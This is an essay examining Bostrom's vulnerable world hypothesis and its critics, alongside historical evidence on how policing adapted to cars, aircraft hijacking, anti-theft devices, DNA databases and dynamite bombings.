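In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. As science advanced, any inventive student could have made the same discovery. If the government had banned nuclear physics, unemployed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly.

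Bostrom supposes that after a few cities were destroyed, governments would try to confiscate glass and batteries. They might execute people on the spot for possessing them, pay informants and raid private homes. A few people would still destroy cities for revenge, for ransom money or just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapses, and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

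His vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present world order, which he describes by three features:

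- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few belong to the undeterrable minority.

The weapon doesn't have to be as easy to make as the one in the story. Bostrom imagines a bomb of a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world, though groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, would be much more dangerous. But if a year's work by the same team could produce a disease capable of killing billions, he thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years. The more harm a single attack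 can do, the harder it must be to carry out for society to remain safe.

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. Nobody knows in advance how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization with a new weapon. It could be one, or it could be thousands. Suppose the number is about as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for each power of ten. Halving the undeterrable minority then prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the minority's old size and its new one. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving the minority would prevent disaster in 5 to 10 percent of cases, which matches the reduction in risk that Bostrom considers plausible.

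He concludes that some technologies would require far more preventive policing than any state now has. As an example, he describes a system in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output. He argues that the system might have to exist before anyone knew which technology it was needed for, because building it would take years and there might be only hours or days of warning.

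He considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He also leaves open whether mass surveillance would be desirable overall, and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories.

False alarms would seriously hamper any such system. Suppose it looks for ten plotters among 100 million people and wrongly flags just 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would produce a million false suspects, or 100,000 for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that standard would allow only 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of one in 100,000. Watching for particular acts, such as assembling the glass and the battery, would probably cause fewer errors than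 guessing at people's intentions. But this works only if the acts look different from ordinary activity, and someone planning an attack with a general-purpose technology may look like any other user until late in the plan.

### Is individual destructive power growing?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted the belief, held by many people in the technology industry, that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes and computers. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

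He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

This is good evidence against the claim that technology in general has steadily empowered lone killers, but weaker evidence about the future, because Bostrom's argument requires only one exception. He agrees that none has appeared so far. Cost can also be a misleading measure because, as a reader of Hanson's post noted, a thief doesn't pay for what he steals. Likewise, when something is expensive to create but cheap to copy, such as an open-weight AI model, its users don't have to pay the cost of creating it.

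Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases in general. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he thinks policy based on unlikely catastrophes may go wrong in a similar way. For every extreme scenario that would justify more government power, someone can invent another that would justify less, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. This is a fair objection to treating easy nukes as a reason to build the surveillance system now. It applies less to asking how many people could cause mass harm with a particular technology, which researchers can investigate.

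### The dangers of surveillance

Bostrom admits he says "almost nothing" about the downsides of stronger policing and world government, because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that someone looking for new benefits of government power should look just as hard for new drawbacks. The known drawbacks are already serious. Bostrom himself mentions that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that officials could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone worse took power.

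Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could also add to the undeterrable minority. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization, which would mean that a surveillance state could create some of them.

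A novel can't show how large this effect is, and by Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling or halving the minority would change the risk by a similarly small amount. The greater danger is probably that officials could misuse the surveillance system, since a government that can watch everyone all the time has few checks on its power.

Bostrom suggests that careful design could reduce this danger. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He concedes that it is unclear how likely such safeguards are to work in practice. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, looks for a similar compromise, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but wants any response to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions and open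 science.

Ćirković prefers to look for dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can find a fault in a car without monitoring every part because he knows how the parts fit together. With a map of possible technologies, governments could restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everyone. However, attackers could also use the map to decide where to look. Nielsen warns that just knowing a "recipe for ruin" is possible may be almost enough to bring it about, and that scientists find such puzzles very tempting.

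### Motive, patience and organization

An attacker also needs materials. Nielsen recounts an interview in which the American bomb designer Ted Taylor said that a crude nuclear weapon would take plutonium, explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Much of the protection came from the need for plutonium, which governments can guard and an AI model wouldn't supply, even if it explained the physics perfectly. In Bostrom's story, by contrast, people already have all the ingredients in their kitchens.

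The patience and competence an attack requires reduce the number of attackers further. Suppose that of the ten undeterrable people among the 100 million, only one in ten would persist through months of dull work, and only one in ten of those would get hold of the materials. The expected number of attacks would fall from 10 to 0.1. A police force would have to stop 99 percent of plotters to achieve the same reduction, and these obstacles work without surveillance of the population. But they protect people only while the work takes a long time and the materials are scarce, and a technology could change either.

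The need for accomplices is another obstacle. Suppose a plot takes five people, so its leader has to recruit four, and each person he approaches either joins or, with a 20 percent chance, reports him. He has a 41 percent chance of assembling his team undetected. Shavell favors paying larger rewards to people who report crimes from inside organizations. If rewards raised the chance of a report to 40 percent, 13 percent of such plots would get through recruitment. Someone who can use software in place of the other four has no recruits who might report him, whatever the reward.

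## How did policing keep up with cars and air travel?

The car is a good test of whether institutions adopt a new technology in time, because American police could buy the same Fords as everyone else. The United States had about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900, or one for every 9,500 people. It had nearly half a million in 1910, more than 9 million in 1920 and almost 27 million in 1930, or about one for every five people. By 1940, despite the Depression, it had 32 million.

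### The getaway car

A robber in a car could get much farther than one on horseback before someone telephoned a warning to the next town. In December 1911, when the Paris police still relied on horses and bicycles, the Bonnot gang held up a bank messenger in the city and escaped in a stolen car. American gangs soon began using getaway cars too.

Giving the police cars too didn't restore the old balance, because the area they had to search grew more than their speed did. Suppose a horse covers 10 miles in an hour, a car covers 40, and the police start looking half an hour after a bank robbery. A robber on horseback is within 5 miles of the bank, an area of about 79 square miles. A robber in a car is within 20 miles, an area of about 1,260 square miles, which is sixteen times as large and probably has about sixteen times as much road. Police who drive four times as fast as they used to ride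 would still need four times as long to search it.

A faster alarm helps the police more than a faster car. If they learn of the robbery after 5 minutes instead of 30, the driver is still within about 3.3 miles of the bank, and the search area shrinks to 35 square miles, less than half of what it was with horses and a 30-minute delay.

The police got cars early. Akron, Ohio, had an electric patrol wagon in 1899. But an officer in a patrol car was out of touch until he stopped at a telephone. Detroit's police began regular radio broadcasts to their cars in 1928, but officers couldn't answer from the road until 1933, when Bayonne, New Jersey, installed two-way radio.

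Cars also made it harder to identify criminals, because a witness might see only the back of a black Ford. New York began registering cars in 1901, and Massachusetts began issuing number plates in 1903. By about 1920 every state required plates, so police could find a car's registered owner if a witness remembered the number. Driver's licenses spread much more slowly, from Massachusetts and Missouri in 1903 to South Dakota in 1954. Robbers got around the plates by using stolen cars, so that the number identified the car's owner instead of the robber.

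Jurisdiction was a harder problem. A sheriff's authority generally ended at the county line and a state's at its border, and a car could often reach one or the other within the hour. In 1919 Congress passed the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act, known as the Dyer Act, which made it a federal crime to take a stolen car across a state line. The act also proved useful against people wanted mainly for other crimes. When the bank robber John Dillinger broke out of an Indiana jail in March 1934, he stole the sheriff's car and drove it to Chicago. Because he had taken it across a state line, federal agents had the authority to hunt him.

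Within months, Congress made it a federal crime to rob a national bank or to flee across a state line to avoid prosecution for certain serious crimes. It gave agents of what became the FBI general authority to carry guns and make arrests. It also taxed machine guns and required their owners to register them.

The table counts the delay from 1915, a rough date for when cars had become common enough for criminals to use routinely.

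| What the police lacked | What provided it | Year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to identify a car | State number plates | from 1903 | none |
| Authority over stolen cars that left the state | Dyer Act | 1919 | 4 years |
| A way to reach patrol cars | One-way radio in Detroit | 1928 | 13 years |
| A way for patrol cars to reply | Two-way radio in Bayonne | 1933 | 18 years |
| Authority over bank robbers who left the state | Federal crime laws | 1934 | 19 years |

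So it took almost twenty years to assemble a reasonably complete response, or 14 if the count starts five years later and 24 if it starts five years earlier. Even these figures understate the delay, because the radio dates are for the first cities to adopt it, and many towns went without for years.

The harm caused by the delay is hard to measure because the FBI began collecting national crime figures only in 1930. Prohibition and the Depression also affected crime in these decades, so the new laws were not the only reason the famous bank-robbing gangs disappeared in the mid-1930s. But the harm was clearly small enough for the country to survive. Bonnie Parker and Clyde Barrow's gang, one of the deadliest, killed about a dozen people over two years. A twenty-year delay would be far more dangerous if a technology let a gang of that size kill a million people.

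Police needed cars to chase robbers who drove Ford V-8s, but getting the same cars was easier than building a radio network and changing the law, which caused most of the delay. Number plates worked only because the state also required them for millions of harmless drivers.

### Hijackers and the metal detector

Police could not match hijackers by buying the same equipment, as they had with cars, because hijackers seized other people's planes. The first hijacking of an American airliner was on May 1, 1961, when a flight from Miami to Key West was diverted to Cuba. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes (1978) counted seven more by the end of 1967 and 124 in the next five years, before the number fell to one in 1973.

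Until 1972 most hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to avoid prosecution at home. In late 1971 a hijacker known as D. B. Cooper instead demanded $200,000 and a parachute, jumped out over the American West and disappeared. Seventeen others tried the same thing, and the authorities caught or killed every one. The eleven who went to prison got an average of forty-three years. A change to the planes' rear doors also kept them from opening in flight, which made jumping much more dangerous.

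Landes opens his paper with a proposal by Archie Bunker, the bigoted father in the television comedy *All in the Family*, to stop hijackings by arming all passengers. This is a pure form of the equal-access argument, but the government instead disarmed all passengers.

Policing took time to catch up with hijacking, and politics caused much of the delay. The Federal Aviation Administration convened a task force on hijacking in February 1969. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), the airlines had enough political influence to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers, so the task force needed one that most passengers wouldn't notice. One member, the psychologist John Dailey, reviewed more than seventy hijackings and recorded how the hijackers dressed, where they lived and when they traveled.

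In 1970 the major airlines began checking for weapons on passengers who fit a profile of likely hijackers. Armed marshals, about 1,200 at their peak, began flying on selected flights late that year. The airlines did not have to search every passenger and carry-on bag until January 5, 1973. Six weeks later, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers.

Universal screening came almost twelve years after the first hijacking but only five years after the wave began, much faster than the response to the getaway car. It helped that passengers already had to go through a gate, that a few airlines ran most of the flights, and that one federal agency regulated them all. Policing cars had involved millions of drivers, thousands of police departments and forty-eight state legislatures.

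### How much did screening achieve?

Screening began just as hijacking was becoming riskier for hijackers in other ways. Landes reports that the share of hijackers caught within a year fell from 80 percent in 1961–1965 to 15 percent in 1968, then rose to 60 percent in 1972 and 100 percent from 1973 to 1976. Sentences had also become severe, averaging almost thirty years from 1972 to 1974. He wanted to know how much of the decline in hijackings came from screening and how much from the greater risk of capture.

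Because there were so few hijackings, he measured their frequency in several ways. He counted the hijackings in each quarter, which gave him more than sixty observations, though about half of those quarters had none. He also counted the days and the flights between one hijacking and the next. He then estimated how each measure varied with the chance of capture, the chance that a captured hijacker would be imprisoned, and the length of the sentence. Increases in all three were associated with fewer hijackings.

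To account for the possibility that hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway, Landes used hijackings outside the United States as a measure of the fad. These had also surged, from 19 in 1961–1967 to 174 in the next five years, before falling to 56. He estimated that halving foreign hijackings in the peak years would have meant 19 to 23 fewer hijackings in the United States. Raising the average chance of capture from 45 to 80 percent would have meant 68 to 78 fewer, a reduction of 55 to 63 percent. The American capture rate did not predict foreign hijackings, as it should have if its link to hijackings at home had been a coincidence of timing.

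To estimate the effect of screening, Landes fitted his equations to data from before 1973 and projected them forward. He estimated that without screening, and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings between 1973 and the third quarter of 1976 than the 11 that happened. Screening and the higher chance of capture together therefore prevented about 80 to 85 percent of the hijackings that would otherwise have occurred. He attributed about 55 percent of this reduction to screening at the gate and the rest to the greater chance of capture once a hijacking had begun.

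This division is less certain than the total. Landes attributes to screening whatever the higher chance of capture can't explain, so his estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed in 1973. His projection also uses 81 percent as the 1972 chance of capture, well above the 60 percent he reports for that year's hijackers. Starting from the lower figure would attribute more of the effect to capture. But some of the effect he attributes to capture came from screening, because a crew could now reason that a man who claimed to have a bomb was probably bluffing, since he had passed through screening.

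Screening was expensive for each hijacking it prevented. Landes put the extra cost at $194 million over the period, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million per hijacking prevented and about 26 cents per passenger. He calculated that this was worth paying if the average passenger would pay between $77,000 and $219,000 to avoid being hijacked, though he left out the value of the time people spent in line.

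Landes also looked at whether deterrence worked on people with serious mental illness. Courts sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973, and 2 of 12 from 1973 to 1976. If mentally ill hijackers had ignored the new risks while everyone else gave up, their share should have risen. It fell, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that the policies against hijacking reduced ordinary hijackings but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. The criminologist Susan Fahey and her colleagues classed only 122 of the 1,019 hijackings around the world between 1948 and 2007 as terrorism, but a minority of hijackings can do most of the damage. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 walked through the checkpoints with small knives and intended to die. Crews had learned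 to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to land somewhere. The response to the attacks was another barrier, a reinforced cockpit door.

### Hidden trackers and engines that won't start

Economists have measured some later tools more cleanly than Landes could measure screening, because the tools reached certain places, cars or people before others.

LoJack is a small radio transmitter that owners have hidden in their cars so that police with the right receiver can track the car if it is stolen. It went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached twelve markets by the end of 1994. After its introduction, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles, according to the NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. These declines could have had other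 causes, but a general fall in crime is a less likely one, because Ayres and Levitt (1998) found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that other crimes did not change appreciably when LoJack arrived.

Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it protects other people's cars too, whereas a visible device might send thieves to them. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional LoJack was fifteen times its cost, but that the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit. So the buyer's share is less than one and a half times the cost, and could easily be less than the cost. Left to decide for themselves, far too few people will buy such a device, even though anyone can.

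From October 1998, the European Union required all new passenger cars to have engine immobilizers, which prevent a car from starting without the right key. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied thefts of twenty-four car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Because the rule applied to a car based on its date of manufacture, regardless of how likely it was to be stolen, they could compare cars made before and after the device became standard while accounting for model, age and calendar year.

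The immobilizer reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 percent. Some thieves turned to older cars, whose risk rose by about 26 percent, although this estimate is imprecise. The researchers subtract one figure from the other to get a net reduction of 46 percent, but this is only a rough calculation because the two percentages apply to different groups of cars, whose sizes changed every year. The older cars were gradually being scrapped, so the displacement was bound to fade. Preventing each theft cost about 1,500 euros.

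About ten years after the device appeared, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. But this took preparation and technical knowledge, which still kept out teenagers looking for a joyride.

The United States had the same technology but no such rule. Twenty years after immobilizers came on the market, about a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90 percent of Dutch cars. Thieves later exploited this gap, when videos on social media showed how to steal Kia and Hyundai models sold without immobilizers. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the rate of vehicle theft rose from 216 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 322 in 2023, then fell to 197 in 2025, the lowest in twenty years.

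Neither device fits the idea that police and criminals have the same tools. Thieves could buy an immobilizer as easily as anyone else, but it didn't help them steal cars. LoJack gave the police a signal that thieves couldn't see.

### Records that make capture more likely

DNA databases let the police connect blood or hair left at a burglary to someone they would otherwise have had no reason to suspect, though they do nothing to stop the burglary itself.

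Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, compared offenders who left prison just before and just after an American state expanded its DNA database to cover their crime, such as car theft. Only the later group was added to the database, and the two groups were otherwise very similar. In *DNA databases deter crime, without filling prisons*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Doleac reports that being in the database reduced the probability of another conviction by 17 percent for serious violent offenders and 6 percent for serious property offenders. The true effect on reoffending was probably larger, because the database also makes a conviction more likely for anyone who reoffends.

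A change in Danish policy made it possible to separate the two effects. In May 2005 Denmark extended its DNA database to almost everyone charged with a crime that carried a maximum sentence of at least eighteen months. The share of people charged whose DNA went into the database rose from 4 percent to almost 40 percent by October. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged before and after the change and found that registration reduced the share who got a new charge within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent. The effect lasted at least three years.

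A laboratory typically took up to four weeks to process a sample, so a charge that came sooner could not have resulted from a database match. The researchers used only these quick charges to measure how much less people were offending. They used the slower charges to measure how much more often the police caught offenders, and found an increase of 3 to 4 percentage points. From the two figures, they estimated that a 1 percent increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7 percent.

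The Danish estimate implies a large response to a higher chance of being caught. Suppose the police catch the offender in 20 of every 100 crimes, and a DNA database raises the rate from 20 to 22 percent. If the estimate applied to everyone, the number of crimes would fall from 100 to about 77, and even at the higher rate the police would catch 17 offenders instead of 20. But the estimate comes from people who had already been charged with a crime and knew that the police had their DNA. We can't assume that it holds for first-time offenders, let alone for someone who expects to die in an attack.

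The Danish reform took effect in May, but the police didn't fully apply it until October because many officers were on summer vacation and departments were slow to stock the extra sampling kits.

Police software has been harder to evaluate, since departments that buy it usually differ from those that don't. Milan is an exception because it has two police forces with the same objectives, and only one of them used a program called KeyCrime. The program combines victims' reports with security camera footage to link robberies of shops and other businesses to the same offenders (Mastrobuoni, *Algorithms are our next weapon in fighting crime*, Bangkok Post). *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) found that the force with the software solved a larger share of its cases. Which force handled a given robbery was close to random, so this comparison is fairly convincing. Mastrobuoni also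 reports a sharp drop in crime when the program arrived, but this is weaker evidence because something else could have changed in Milan at the same time.

KeyCrime relies on robbers repeating themselves. It can help the police anticipate someone's fifth robbery because they have records of the first four, but a person who plans only one crime leaves no such pattern. DNA databases have the same limitation, since they identify only people whose DNA the police already have. Both tools work best against frequent offenders who commit fairly small crimes, which describes much of ordinary crime but not the attacks that worry Bostrom.

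### Why do the police solve fewer murders than in 1962?

The police now solve a smaller share of murders than they did before they had computers or DNA tests, which is odd if better technology makes them better at catching criminals. In the early 1960s, the clearance rate for murder in the United States was over 90 percent. *Unsolved Shootings* (Cook 2026) describes how it fell through the 1970s and 1980s and leveled off at around 60 percent in the 1990s. *Explaining the Extraordinary Decline in Chicago's Homicide Arrest Rates, 1965 to 1994* (Cook and Lopez 2024) reports that the city's arrest rate fell from 91 to 57 percent.

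One explanation is that murders have become harder to solve. A husband who kills his wife is an obvious suspect, but witnesses to a drive-by shooting may know little or be afraid to talk. Police solved only about half of murders in 2020, and many scholars and police officials explained this in similar terms in The Marshall Project's *As Murders Spiked, Police Solved About Half in 2020* (2022). Some victims' families instead thought that police spent too much energy on things other than solving crimes.

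Cook thinks the long decline in the share of murders that led to an arrest mostly reflected better police work. The police of the early 1960s seem to have been careless about whom they arrested, especially when the victim was Black, and murders of Black victims account for almost all of the decline. The share of murders that led to a conviction rose over the same period. Lawyers for poor defendants also became more widely available in these years, and Cook suspects that the police learned to wait until they had a case that would stand up in court.

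For example, in a hypothetical city with 100 murders a year, the police at first arrest someone for 90 of them, and the courts convict in 40. Thirty years later, the police arrest someone for 60, and the courts convict in 45. The clearance rate has fallen by a third, although more murderers are going to prison. The example shows why the old 90 percent is a poor standard for judging modern police. A high clearance rate could also partly reflect how many innocent people the police were willing to arrest.

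Asher (2026), in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, used the FBI's monthly data to estimate a murder clearance rate of 66.5 percent for 2025, up from about 50 percent in 2021 and 2022. That would match or beat every year since 1999. He says the rate rose mainly because there were far fewer murders to investigate and a smaller share of them involved guns, which make a murder harder to solve.

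Part of the rise may come from how the FBI calculates the rate. It divides the number of murders solved in a year, including older cases, by the number committed that year. Say a department always solves 45 percent of murders in the year they happen and another 15 percent the next year, for a steady rate of 60 percent. If murders then fall from 100 to 82, about the decline that the FBI reports for 2025, the department solves 37 new cases and 15 old ones. Its official rate rises to 63 percent without any improvement in its work.

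The rates are much lower for other crimes. The FBI reports that police cleared 47.4 percent of violent crimes and 17.4 percent of property crimes in 2025. Yet burglary fell by 74 percent from 2006 to 2025. The share of burglaries that large American police departments solved barely changed from 1981 to 2013, so a much higher risk of capture probably doesn't explain the decline. Better security may explain it, but the evidence is limited. As of 2013, van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms alone reduce burglary.

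Money and staff also matter for solving crimes. In Durham, North Carolina, Cook and a colleague found that police made an arrest in 46 percent of gun murders between 2017 and 2021, but in only 16 percent of shootings where the victim survived. Whether a victim survives depends largely on luck, so the shooters in both groups were probably equally dangerous. Departments put more work into murders. Denver set up a unit to investigate nonfatal shootings as thoroughly as murders, and its arrest rate rose in the first year. Boston hired more homicide detectives, trained them better and standardized their procedures, and it also solved more cases.

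AI may be starting to contribute. A reader of Asher's post, who had met Baltimore's chief of criminal investigations, wrote that the city's police now use it to search camera footage, license plate records, ballistics and phone data to identify suspects sooner. The chief had also mentioned better management, more investigators and civilians taking over some of the detectives' tasks. Murders were also falling, so detectives had more time for each case. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the improvement came from AI.

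## When did a technology open to everyone leave attackers ahead?

Between 1880 and 1914, governments owned far more high explosive than the people bombing them, but it gave them almost no protection. Two later cases count just as much against the equal-access argument. Burglary rose sharply in the United States while the country was getting richer, and cheap drones have let gangs and insurgents attack forces much larger than their own.

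### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for miners and railroad builders, who had been using nitroglycerin, a highly unstable liquid. In 1866, inspectors opened a crate of it in a San Francisco freight office, and the explosion destroyed the office and killed 15 people. *Dynamite* (Stubblefield, 2026) reports that California banned the transport of nitroglycerin and confiscated private stocks. Dynamite escaped these bans because it was much safer to handle. It cost 36 cents a pound in Oregon (Cronin, 2020, *Technology and Strategic Surprise*). American dynamite companies complained that anyone could walk in and leave with a case of it, and in 1903 a manager in New York asked for a law to restrict sales.

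The historian Paul Avrich, whom Stubblefield quotes, called dynamite "a great equalizing force" that let workmen stand up to armies and police. Dynamite added little to the destructive power of an army, which already had artillery, but it allowed a shoemaker with a grievance to wreck a café.

In 1881 Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb. From then until 1885, Irish republicans known as Fenians bombed police buildings, barracks and underground stations in Britain. Anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state, then attacked rulers, theaters and cafés, hoping to inspire an uprising.

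Anarchist attacks terrified people but killed few. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia from 1880 to 1914. That is fewer than five deaths a year, and it includes people who were shot or stabbed. Anarchists also assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912, more than any other terrorist group in history. They used guns, a dagger and a sharpened file, so dynamite deserves less blame than its reputation suggests. Jensen thinks newspapers created much of the fear by presenting unrelated crimes as one worldwide movement.

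The violence was far worse in Russia, where political killers murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907. Jensen cites an estimate that anarchists were responsible for at least half of these murders. Russian revolutionaries had already been using dynamite for decades. The new factor was the revolution of 1905, which had temporarily broken the state's authority.

### Why the state's own explosives didn't help

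Dynamite made bombers stronger but barely helped the state stop them, although both sides had it. An army can use explosives against a fortress, but not against an unknown lodger in a boarding house. In the ratio form, the defender's investment should therefore include only what helps to stop the attack, which in this case meant informers, detectives and guards. If the state's explosives were counted instead, a bomber with one kilogram facing a state with a million would wrongly appear to have about one chance in a million.

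The police often didn't know who the anarchists were. Jensen explains that most countries didn't require passports before the First World War, and that fingerprinting spread slowly. The United States had no central system for identifying criminals until the 1920s. In 1900, an Italian immigrant from Paterson, New Jersey, returned to Italy and killed King Umberto. Paterson was one of the largest anarchist centers in the country, but its police chief, who spoke no Italian, told reporters that the town had no anarchists.

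Britain had started regulating explosives before the Fenian bombings began. The *Explosives Act, 1875* covered dynamite by name, and section 43 let the government ban any explosive it considered especially dangerous. The Act did not prevent the bombings, probably in part because the Fenians were based in the United States, beyond the reach of British inspectors.

Parliament added the *Explosive Substances Act 1883* two years into that campaign. It punished anyone who maliciously caused a dangerous explosion, even if it did no harm, and required people caught with explosives in suspicious circumstances to show a lawful purpose. Both rules fit Shavell's advice to punish dangerous acts before they do harm. Germany, Austria and Belgium passed laws against the criminal use of explosives within about three years.

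London's police also created the Special Branch, a political detective force that foiled several anarchist bombings in the 1890s. No anarchist managed to attack a ruler or statesman on British soil.

International cooperation took longer. In September 1898 an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elizabeth of Austria in Switzerland, and European governments met in Rome that winter for the first international conference on terrorism. The conference encouraged police to identify suspects by fixed features of the face, such as the shape of the ear, a skill that took thirty two-hour lessons to learn. Police officials also met secretly during the conference and agreed to exchange more information, which Jensen considers more important. Howard Vincent, the British delegate who had arranged these meetings, said the conference had prevented attacks for a year and a half, roughly the time that passed before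 King Umberto was murdered. Jensen can't identify any particular attack that the formal agreements stopped.

### Did the police end the bombings?

Italy changed its policing more than most countries. Its police never found the people who set off a deadly bomb outside parliament in the 1890s. After 1900, Italy sent officers to hire informers among emigrants in New York, Buenos Aires, London and elsewhere. In June 1906, police found three bombs near a railway line shortly before the king was due to travel on it, and in 1911 they arrested three anarchists who apparently meant to attack him in Turin. By the First World War, anarchist terrorism had almost disappeared as an issue in Italian politics.

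But Italy's government had changed its policies too. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated it in these years, gave unions and strikers more freedom, so angry workers had other ways to fight. He refused to pass special laws against anarchists. When one tried to shoot the king in 1912, Giolitti avoided using the word "anarchist" and kept the man's picture out of most newspapers. Because the policing and the politics changed together, their effects are hard to separate. Jensen thinks good intelligence helped but was not the main reason for the decline in most of Europe.

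Spain is his best evidence that a harsh response can fail. It passed special laws and created special police squads, but the violence continued. Police brutality and unjust trials created martyrs and provoked acts of revenge. In Barcelona, the authorities paid an informer named Joan Rull to find bombs, but he was planting them himself.

Hammes (2020) gives regulation more credit in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of *Power to the People* by Cronin, a scholar of international security. Cronin argues that controls on explosives reduced bombings in Europe. The United States didn't regulate dynamite effectively, and anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934. Spain isn't a counterexample, because its laws punished anarchists and their supporters more than they restricted sales. Still, 216 bombings over 67 years is only about three a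 year, while the *New York Times* reported about one a month in Chicago alone by 1908, so political bombers were probably a minority of the criminals who took advantage of easy sales.

### Why some inventions spread to violent groups

Cronin's explanation starts with who can get a new technology. Governments control the important inventions in a period of closed innovation, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In a period of open innovation, anyone can buy new inventions, alter them and find uses the inventors never considered. She thinks the late nineteenth century was such a period and the present is another.

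She writes that violent groups look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. They also favor weapons that work in many settings, combine well with other new technologies, have symbolic power and lend themselves to unexpected uses. Dynamite had all of these traits. Boyd Brown explains in a discussion of Cronin's book by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-14*, that armies wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found dynamite too violent and unstable. Bombers therefore had more reason than armies to work out what dynamite could do. Governments were also reluctant to restrict a product that mines and railroads depended on, and competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties.

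Hammes reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings listed by Cronin's team took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. This fits Cronin's view that access matters, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew how many people lived that close to a factory. Manufacturers built near mines, railroads and cities, where strikes and political violence were also most common.

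The list of traits explains the past better than it predicts which inventions will be dangerous. The political scientist Deborah Avant objected that almost all of these traits also make a product useful to everyone else. A bicycle has most of them. Cronin replied that she had deliberately studied two weapons with an outsized effect, though she also examined why guncotton, ballistite and gelignite did not catch on as dynamite did. Even these exceptions depend on the period, because the Irish Republican Army used a lot of gelignite in the twentieth century.

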